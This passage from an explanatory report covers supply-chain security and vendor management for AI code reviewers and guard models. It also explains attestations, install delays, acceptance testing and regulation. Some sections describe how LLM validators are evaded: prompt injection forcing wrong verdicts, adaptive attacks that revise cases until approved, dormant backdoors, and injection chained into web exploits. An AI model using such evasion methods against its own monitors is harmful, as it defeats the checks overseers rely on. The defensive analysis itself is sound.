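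The project has an interest in defending its own standard, but it concedes the main limitation. Once an attacker's code runs inside a trusted build process, the attestation accurately describes a build that its owner never intended. A customer who checked for TanStack's usual repository and workflow would have accepted the malicious packages. Version 1.2 of the standard adds a Source Track, which records whether a code change had the required review. This can expose an unreviewed change in the repository, but the TanStack attackers inserted their code during the build.

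According to the project, both runs that published the malicious packages ended with the status "failure", so an alert for releases from failed runs would have caught them within minutes. An independent party can also rebuild a package from the same source and compare the files. An attack that affects only the original build process then shows up as a difference.

Many packages have no attestation to check. PyPI (2025) reports that 17% of the year's uploads included one, and more than 20% came through Trusted Publishing. These are shares of uploads, so they don't show what share of downloaded packages have attestations. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites a study of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA, which found that the main obstacles to adoption were difficult implementation and unclear communication.

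An attestation may also prove less than a customer expects. PyPI accepts two kinds. The weaker kind identifies the trusted publisher that uploaded a file, while the SLSA kind links the file to its source commit and build. According to PyPI (2026), a release has "full provenance" if every file has either kind. Nesbitt found that one file in a recent version of pip, Python's standard installer, had only the weaker kind. A customer who wants to trace a validator to its source code therefore has to check which kind of attestation its files have.

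### The Guardrails AI release under four controls

The malicious Guardrails AI release, version 0.10.1, came through the project's own accounts and went undetected for about two hours. The table shows how four common controls would probably have performed against it.

| Control | Would it have blocked version 0.10.1? |
|---|---|
| Pinning to 0.10.0 | Yes, for customers who had pinned it before the attack |
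| Publisher's signature | Only if the attacker could not use the signing key |
| Provenance attestation | Only if the malicious upload lacked one and customers required it |
| Three-day wait | Yes, for every installation that observed it |

Pinning by hash is stronger than pinning by version number, because PyPI lets maintainers add files to an existing release. Until July 2026 they could do this at any time, so an attacker with a publishing token could have added a malicious file to a version that customers already trusted. Help Net Security's *PyPI hardens package security with new upload restrictions* (2026) reports that PyPI now rejects new files once a release is more than 14 days old. A customer who checks hashes would reject an unknown file even within those 14 days. But someone who first installed the package on the evening of the attack could have pinned the hash of the malicious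 file.

Pinning a version doesn't always fix the code that a user installs. After the attack, the maintainers advised users in OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026) to pin version 0.10.0 and, while PyPI had the project in quarantine, to install it from a version tag on GitHub. The maintainers had confirmed that the tag was clean, but anyone who still held a working token could have moved it to different code, as the attackers did with Trivy's tags. A commit hash would have been safer because it identifies the exact contents.

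Whether a publisher's signature would have helped depends on where the project kept the signing key. If the key had been among the deployment secrets the attacker stole, the malicious release would have had a valid signature. A key on a device in a maintainer's desk would have blocked the attack if customers checked for the signature and the maintainer noticed that the signing request was unexpected. However, a person would also have to approve every genuine release.

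Whether provenance exposes a malicious file depends on how the attacker uploaded it. According to Nesbitt, the first malicious releases in the December 2024 attack on the machine-learning package Ultralytics came through the project's own release process and had valid attestations, while a later batch, uploaded with a stolen token, had none. The account of stolen deployment secrets suggests that the Guardrails AI attacker may also have used a stolen token. Even then, customers could have rejected the release for lacking attestations only if the project normally supplied them, and it is unclear whether it did.

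In November 2026, about six months after the attack, PyPI began warning users when a project that used to supply attestations stops doing so. Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (2026) describes the warning as a notice on the project's page. The notice would have no effect on an automatic updater that never opens the page.

Waiting three days to install new versions would have been the most reliable control for customers who had not already pinned a version. The malware was detected after two hours, and a delay works however the attacker got in. The delay would have had to cover every way of installing updates, because a company whose update tool waited three days could still have received the malware if an employee installed the newest version by hand.

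### Waiting periods and security fixes

In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day wait the default in Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates to outside packages. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub delays version updates so malware gets caught first* (2026), a review of 21 widely reported attacks found that defenders usually caught the malicious version within hours. That sample favours fast detection, because an attack that nobody has noticed can't be widely reported. A three-day wait would have given no protection against the malicious npm package that Koi found, which was still available nearly two years after another project had flagged an earlier version.

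PyPI's records suggest that three days is long enough for it to handle most malware reports. PyPI says that in 2025 it handled 66% of reports within four hours and 92% within 24 hours, though a few took up to four days. These times exclude any delay before somebody reported the package.

Waiting also delays repairs, so Dependabot exempts security updates, as GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) explains. Suppose the shop receives 550 updates a year, and waiting three days would prevent 0.1 malware infections a year. Fifty of the updates fix flaws described in public advisories. If each of these has a 1 in 200 chance of leading to an attack on the shop during a three-day delay, delaying them all would cause 0.25 attacks a year, more than the wait prevents. Another ten updates fix flaws that nobody has announced, with a chance of 1 in 1,000 each. Delaying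 only those would cause 0.01 attacks a year. In this example, waiting helps only if the fixes for publicly known flaws are exempt, assuming all the incidents are equally harmful.

An exemption can also help attackers if it removes other checks, as LiteLLM's relaxed approval rule did in October. A security update needs to skip the wait, but it can still go through hash checks and testing on an isolated machine.

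If everyone waited before installing new releases, some attacks would take longer to find. Researchers would presumably have found the Guardrails AI release even if no customer had installed it, but LiteLLM's March release was discovered only after a user installed it. GitHub also warns that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Adds 3-Day Dependabot Cooldown to Limit Poisoned Package Adoption* (2026). A backdoor in a validator's judgment would be dormant, because the validator could behave normally until the attacker needed the backdoor.

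### Remote attestation for a hosted validator

A customer of a hosted reviewer has no files to hash, but remote attestation could provide some evidence of which validator produced a verdict. It relies on a processor that holds a private key installed by the manufacturer. The processor hashes the validator program as it starts, and the program hashes the model and rules that it loads. The customer sends a random number, and the processor signs it together with the hashes, so the vendor cannot reuse an old answer. The signed statement also contains a public key whose matching private key exists only in that machine's protected memory. The validator signs its verdicts with that private key, so the customer can check that they came from the same machine.

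Model hashes could reveal when a vendor changes models, as Copilot does when its preferred model is unavailable. But if no outsider has tested the model, a matching hash proves only that the vendor is still running the same one. An independent tester could solve this by evaluating a version and publishing the results with its hash.

The proof has other gaps. If the vendor removes part of a pull request before passing it to the validator, the verdict is genuine but covers only what remains. The validator can close this gap by including a hash of its input in each signed verdict. If the validator sends the code to a model on another machine, the proof doesn't cover that model unless the other machine supplies its own proof. Attestation also depends on the hardware keeping its key secret, and in 2018 researchers extracted such a key from Intel's SGX system with an attack called Foreshadow. Even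 with perfect hardware, a prompt injection can make the correct validator return a wrong verdict.

### A genuine update that crashed millions of machines

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file of detection rules. The file did come from CrowdStrike, so checking its origin would not have revealed the fault. According to the company's root-cause analysis, a new rule needed 21 pieces of information, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's automated content check was designed on the wrong assumption that the program would supply all 21, so it approved the file. When the program tried to read the missing piece, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines.

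Many customers had chosen to delay new versions of CrowdStrike's program. This did not protect them because the delay did not apply to rule files, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once so that it could respond quickly to new threats. A company that pins its validator's package but lets the vendor update the rules or model automatically is exposed in the same way.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. If it had first sent the file to 1% of machines and waited two hours, about 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million, assuming the crashes were spread evenly. A staged release limits the damage to the customers the update has reached when someone notices the fault, so each pause has to last longer than detection usually takes. CrowdStrike promised to introduce staged releases for these files and give customers more control over when they receive them.

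A validator that has become more lenient is harder to notice than one that crashes. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, the validator rejected 133. Suppose a new rule set misses ten bad changes that the old one caught, so the number falls to 123. A vendor that gave the new rules to one group of customers and the old rules to another would need about 17,500 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The shop, with 12,000 changes a year, could not do this alone. It would do better to run both versions on the same changes, follow only the old one's verdicts, and have a person examine every disagreement, including the ten missed changes.

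A company also needs a way to return to the previous version. OPA keeps its old rules when a new bundle fails verification, but a genuine bundle that contains a mistake still passes. The company could therefore test the validator after each update on a few changes whose correct verdicts are known, and restore the old rules if any verdict is wrong. The old version must already be on the machine, and a separate program must restore it. Many of the computers that CrowdStrike's file crashed could not stay running long enough to download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand.

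Restoring old rules conflicts with protection against replay. A TUF client that has seen version 42 will refuse version 41, even if 42 is faulty. The vendor can solve this by signing the contents of version 41 again as version 43. For the shop's own machine to go back to version 41 automatically, it needs an exception, which an attacker could exploit by making version 42 fail. The shop could limit the exception to the previous version and to a few hours, and have a person review every change during that time.

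## Choosing, testing and replacing a vendor's validator

A company that buys a validator depends on the vendor's decisions, including when to change the model and when to end the service. It can influence some of these decisions through the contract and test the effects of others itself. Contracts, laws and product documents show what a vendor has promised or must do, but not whether the vendor does it.

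### What to ask before buying

Suppose the online shop is choosing a new vendor for its hosted code reviewer. It needs written answers on seven points.

| Point | Question for the vendor | Why the shop needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Which model gives the verdict, and in which version? | The shop's guard model may share it |
| Subcontractors | Who else runs the model, stores data or supplies tools? | A break-in at any of them could reach the shop |
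| Data retention | How long does the vendor keep submitted code, and does it train on it? | The code is private, and so are the shop's test cases |
| Update notice | How much warning comes before a change that can alter verdicts? | Earlier test results may no longer apply |
| Right to test | May the shop submit attacks of its own? | Terms of service often forbid attempts to get round safeguards |
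| Incident notice | What counts as an incident, and how soon will the vendor report it? | The shop may have to cancel keys or recheck old approvals |
| Exit terms | How long does the service continue after notice, and what records can the shop keep? | The shop needs time to test a replacement |

A contract's definition of a security incident matters as much as its deadline for reporting one. Contracts usually define an incident as unauthorised access to systems or data. A flaw that makes the reviewer approve one type of bad change involves no such access, so the vendor might never report it. The shop should ask for notice of these flaws too, including the dates affected, so that it knows which approvals to recheck.

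"Material change" is similarly vague. A vendor may consider a new prompt minor, although the laboratory tests showed that the prompt can strongly affect how well a judge resists attack. A better clause would cover any change to the model, prompt, thresholds or rules that can alter a verdict.

Lawyers who advise banks make similar suggestions. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, published a framework for examining how banks use AI. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, a law firm's summary, warns that an existing vendor may change its underlying model or add AI agents without any change to the contract. It suggests an addendum covering downstream AI providers, training on customer data, material changes, incident reports, audit rights and liability. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For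 "Super Intelligence"* (2026), which uses the US government's new name for AI, advises customers to write limits they can test. The shop could test a clause giving the reviewer read-only access to two named repositories, but not a promise of "secure review". The OCC doesn't require either firm's suggested terms.

A small shop will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms, but it can still decide how much authority to give the validator. If the vendor won't name the base model or give notice of updates, the shop could let the validator comment on changes but not approve them.

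### A component inventory

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, with their versions and suppliers. An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) adds models, training data and similar items. Two common SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can now describe machine-learning models.

A list of components alone doesn't tell the shop what to do when one of them fails. According to Mayer Brown, the OCC's framework contemplates an inventory that links each use of AI to its owner, provider, permissions, deployment status, monitoring and fail-over arrangements. A short version for the shop might combine the two kinds of list:

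| Component | Exact version | Supplier and base model | Access | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI code reviewer | Vendor's label "2026-11", no hash available | Hosted vendor, model M | Reads pull requests | A person reviews |
| Analyser inside the reviewer | Unknown | Vendor's subcontractor | Unknown | Unknown |
| Guard model | File hash 9f3c… | Public download, adapted from model M | No network | Block the merge |
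| Program that loads the guard | Version 0.10.0, hash 41be… | Open-source project | No network | Block the merge |
| Rule set | Version 41, signed | The shop | None | Keep the last valid version |

If researchers report a malicious release of the loading program, the shop can check within minutes whether it has that version. The table also shows that the reviewer and the guard model both depend on model M, which the shop could not have learned from the product names. The shop can use the second row to decide what to ask the vendor next. At CodeRabbit, researchers were able to read the service's credentials through an analyser of this kind.

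The inventory is only as accurate as the suppliers' answers, and the shop cannot check what runs on the vendor's servers. Even a complete inventory would not reveal a backdoor in the guard model. The inventory also goes out of date with every update, so a program should produce as much of it as possible from the installed files.

### An acceptance test on private cases

Before giving the new reviewer any authority, the shop tests it on 300 attack cases, which are flawed changes it should reject, and 600 sound changes. The shop builds both sets mainly from its own old code and keeps them private, because a vendor may have trained its model on any published benchmark. A person confirms that the flaw in each attack case is real and still works if it has been disguised.

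Testing a hosted validator means sending test cases to the vendor, so the contract should forbid the vendor from keeping the cases or training on them. The buyer can also hold back some cases for a later test, in case the vendor keeps the first set anyway.

Suppose the reviewer rejects all 300 attacks. Its wrong-acceptance rate in the test is zero, but its true rate, p, may be higher. The chance of seeing no misses in 300 independent cases is

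(1 − p)^300

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

or about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, a perfect result would occur less than one time in 20. A convenient approximation when there are no misses is to divide 3 by the number of cases. One miss in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and three would raise it to about 2.6%. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 cases without a miss.

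The bound applies only to cases like those in the test. If 30 of the 300 cases contain false comments and the rest contain plain mistakes, the bound for false comments alone is nearly 10%. The cases also have to be independent. If the shop made 30 slight variants of each of ten flaws, and the reviewer treats all variants of a flaw alike, the test effectively has only ten cases and the bound is 26%.

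The 1% also doesn't apply to an adaptive attacker. The attack by Gong and colleagues got past the Sonnet 5 reviewer in 6% of cases in the first round and 21% over five rounds. A test with fixed cases measures something close to the first-round rate.

To estimate the second, the shop can hire testers and let them use the reviewer's explanations to revise each case up to four times after the first attempt. It counts a case as a miss if the reviewer approves any version that still contains the flaw. With 60 cases and no misses, the upper bound would be about 5%, and it would apply only to attackers no better than those testers.

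The shop should decide what result it will accept before it sees any results. Requiring zero misses is strict, because a reviewer with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the 1% bound, would get through 300 cases without a miss only 22% of the time. Most of the validators in the laboratory tests would fail immediately. The shop will probably have to choose among products that all miss something, so it should limit what the chosen one can approve accordingly.

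The 600 sound changes show how often the reviewer rejects a change it should accept. If it rejects 30 of them, its wrong-rejection rate in the test is 5%, and the true rate is probably between 3.5% and 7%. In a year with 10,800 sound changes, that would mean about 380 to 760 wrong rejections. Programmers who face that many may start to ignore the reviewer or press for exceptions.

### Repeating the test after an update

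The shop runs the same cases on the old and new versions and compares the verdicts case by case. Suppose the 300 attack cases give this result:

| | New version rejects | New version accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Old version rejects | 282 | 6 |
| Old version accepts | 3 | 9 |

The old version missed 12 attacks and the new one missed 15. The versions disagreed on nine cases, and the old one was right on six. If both versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time, so the totals don't show that the new version is worse.

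The six new misses still matter because each is a known attack that now works. If all six expose access keys, the shop can add a fixed rule for keys or refuse the update. Before doing either, it should run the old version twice, because a model's result can change between runs. If those two runs differ on eight cases, nine differences between the old and new versions are not unusual.

The shop can then run both versions side by side on real changes, as it would with a new rule set, but only if the vendor keeps both available. It could not do this under a contract that requires 30 days' notice but lets the vendor replace the old version on the first day. With a 30-day overlap, the shop could compare the versions on about 1,000 of its own changes.

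### Changes that the vendor does not announce

Perspective API shows how much can change without notice. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered this free service since 2017. It scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1, and Jigsaw defines toxicity as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. Newspapers used it to moderate readers' comments, and AI researchers used it to check language models' outputs.

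*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the service. It reports that Jigsaw retrained the model without a changelog and gave users no way to pin a version. Jigsaw announced updates only in an online group, and said it could not cover all of them there.

In a 2023 study, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version of the tool that first scored them. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%, which implies it had been about 20,000. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark.

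The later version may have been more accurate, since some of the original labels were probably wrong. But a company that blocked every text above a fixed score would have started letting many more of these texts through without changing any setting.

A customer can look for unannounced changes by submitting the same test cases every day. If an update alters 5% of verdicts, the chance that at least one verdict changes is 64% with 20 daily cases and over 99% with 100. The customer would have to allow for ordinary variation between runs, and would miss an update that affects only a type of flaw absent from the daily set. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports the OCC's view that validating a system once may be insufficient when a model update or a third party's modification can alter its behaviour.

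### Gaps in coverage

A validator can pass every test for the attacks it is meant to catch and still leave another attack that no component checks for. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) describe eight kinds of attack that use a language model to exploit an ordinary weakness in a web application. In one, the attacker gets the model to request an internal address that outsiders cannot reach. In their paper, *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, they looked through the validators that Guardrails AI offers and found several against prompt injection in general, but these "did not directly apply to most of our cases", except for one that checks database queries.

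This judgment concerns the validators' purpose, and the study doesn't report how often they caught or missed the attacks. It still matters to a buyer who assumes that a catalogue of security validators covers most security problems. The shop can list the harms it wants to prevent and the control responsible for each. The reviewer checks for SQL injection, and the rule set checks for access keys. If the list has no control for requests to internal addresses, the shop can block them in the application and at the network, as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend, without buying another validator.

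Some gaps come from undocumented limits. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, and that its published documentation did not mention this. An acceptance test can find such a limit by including long files that contain the same flaw, placed at a different point in each file.

Other gaps can appear when a customer uses a validator for a purpose it wasn't designed for, even one that sounds similar. One study that Hartmann and colleagues cite compared Perspective's toxicity scores with human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. At the best cut-off, the F1 score was only 0.33 out of 1.

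### Several products with one base model

Two validators in the sample inventory were adapted from model M, so their errors are likely to be correlated. The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* addresses a similar problem by advising banks to consider the combined risk of models that share assumptions, data or methods.

If a vendor won't name its base model, the shop can compare the two validators' errors. Suppose each validator misses 12 of the 300 attack cases. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same case only about 0.5 times on average (300 × 0.04 × 0.04). If they share eight misses, the second validator catches only four of the 12 attacks that the first one misses. Whatever the cause of the overlap, the second validator then adds less protection than the shop would expect from its test score alone.

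If one company runs model M for both vendors, an outage at that company or a decision to retire the model could stop both products at once. A backup reviewer should therefore use a different model run by a different company.

### What to do when the vendor is down

Suppose the hosted reviewer is unavailable for two working days a year, and the shop's programmers submit 100 changes on those days. As in the earlier example of 1,000 changes, 10% should be rejected and the reviewer normally catches 88% of those, so it would have stopped about nine bad changes if it had been available.

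If the shop lets everything through, those nine changes reach customers, and repairing the damage costs $13,500, at an average of $1,500 each. If the shop blocks everything until the reviewer returns, the delays cost $6,000, at $60 each. Letting everything through would be cheaper only if the average bad change cost less than about $670.

The shop could also sort the changes by risk. If 40 of the 100 affect only style sheets, it can let those merge and have a person review the other 60 at $50 each, for $3,000. This assumes that none of the nine bad changes is among the 40 and that the person catches as many as the reviewer would have.

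Letting everything through during an outage costs much more if an attacker might take advantage of it. Vendors often announce outages on public status pages, so an attacker can wait for one. If there is a 1 in 20 chance each year that somebody uses an outage to insert code that does $500,000 of damage, the expected yearly cost rises by $25,000, to $38,500.

Blocking lets anyone who can take the vendor offline stop the shop from releasing an urgent repair, so the shop should name someone who can approve emergency changes by hand. It should also apply its outage rule when a single review times out. Once the reviewer is working again, the shop should send it anything that merged unreviewed.

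### When a service ends

A vendor can also withdraw a validator, as Jigsaw is doing with Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not offer direct support for moving to another tool. It stopped accepting requests for access or higher usage limits after February 2026. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind.

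Many customers built processes around Perspective, which spread partly because it was free. Hartmann and colleagues report that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread for people who run forums on the Discourse software, one user suggests switching to general language models. Another says that Discourse's customers already use such a feature and can adapt it to their own communities. These few posts don't show what most customers will do. Switching would replace a specialised classifier with an LLM judge, which can follow a community's own rules but is also open to prompt injection, so it needs a new set of attack tests.

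The old settings will not carry over either. A score of 0.8 from a new tool may not mean what 0.8 meant on Perspective. The customer has to choose a new cut-off using texts that people have labelled, and compare false positives and false negatives. Jigsaw's customers can run the old and new tools side by side only until the end of December.

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so customers will still be able to compare a replacement with Perspective on those texts. But they shouldn't choose the replacement that agrees most closely with Perspective's scores. In Jigsaw's own early evaluations, Perspective scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. A replacement with the same fault would agree with Perspective more closely than an accurate one would.

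The notice period in a contract should be longer than the time the customer needs to find and test a replacement. If that takes the shop four months, a 30-day clause would leave it without a tested reviewer for three. The shop should also export its old inputs and verdicts before the service closes. It should cancel the old vendor's access to its repositories too, since LiteLLM's October incident began with a key that should have been cancelled months earlier.

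A company that has downloaded a guard model can keep using its copy after the publisher stops maintaining it, but nobody will retrain the model against new attacks or fix the program that loads it.

### What European law requires

The European texts below do not name AI validators. Whether they apply depends on who uses the validator and what system it belongs to.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it sets no maximum wrong-acceptance rate. Where appropriate, the systems must include measures against corrupted training data, tampering with pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model make a mistake. The article lists backup or fail-safe plans as measures that may help achieve robustness.

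Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. This could support a customer's request for test access or details of the base model. The duty does not cover suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A bank that downloads a small open-source guard model may therefore have no supplier who is required to sign such an agreement.

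Neither article applies yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the relevant parts of the Act will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, which include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, give the same date, which replaces the original 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys, the new date is 2 August 2028. The shop's code reviewer would probably remain outside these rules, because Annex III does not list checking an online shop's software.

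The Cyber Resilience Act covers software sold in the EU. It is more likely to apply to a commercial validator that customers install than to a purely hosted service, which is generally outside the Act unless it is a necessary remote part of such a product. Manufacturers must check the outside components they use, handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period that is normally at least five years, and draw up an SBOM of at least the top-level components. They don't have to give customers the SBOM, so a buyer who wants it needs a contract term. Most duties apply from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must send authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability. It is unclear whether a method of misleading a model would count as a vulnerability.

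The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial companies since January 2025, comes closest to the shop's seven points. It requires contracts for technology services to cover subcontracting, the location and return of data, help during incidents, and termination. For services that support critical or important functions, it adds audit rights, notice of developments that could seriously affect the service, and a transition period on exit. It doesn't tell a bank how to test a validator's verdicts. The shop isn't a financial company. However, a vendor that sells to European banks should already have such terms in its contracts and might offer them to other customers.

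### American guidance and voluntary standards

Under guidance that the Federal Reserve and other US bank regulators issued jointly in April 2026, a bank should understand a vendor's model even if the code and data are proprietary. It should learn how the vendor designed the model, what data the vendor used and how well the model performs, and should keep checking the model in use. But the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, such as an LLM judge, and software that follows fixed rules, such as a set of text patterns. A guard model that only calculates a score might be covered. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following the guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the guidance, says the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including the excluded kinds.

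The OCC's November framework does apply to generative and agentic AI. It is a tool for examiners and creates no new requirements for banks. The framework suggests that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure increase, and that technical sophistication is a poor measure of risk (OCC, 2026). In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. By the same reasoning, a simple validator that can release payment software needs stricter controls than an advanced one that only comments.

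Rules on banks' suppliers are also changing. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that in September four US agencies proposed to replace their 2023 guidance with a less prescriptive version. Banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. According to Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026), the agencies have extended the comment period to 16 December and plan to keep the 2023 guidance until the new text is final.

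Companies outside banking can use voluntary guidance from two sources. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to monitor third-party AI, including pre-trained models, and to plan for its failure. OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications that use language models includes the supply chain, and recommends checking suppliers and keeping an inventory of components. Neither has separate requirements for validators, so a vendor could truthfully claim to follow both without having measured its validator's wrong-acceptance rate under attack.
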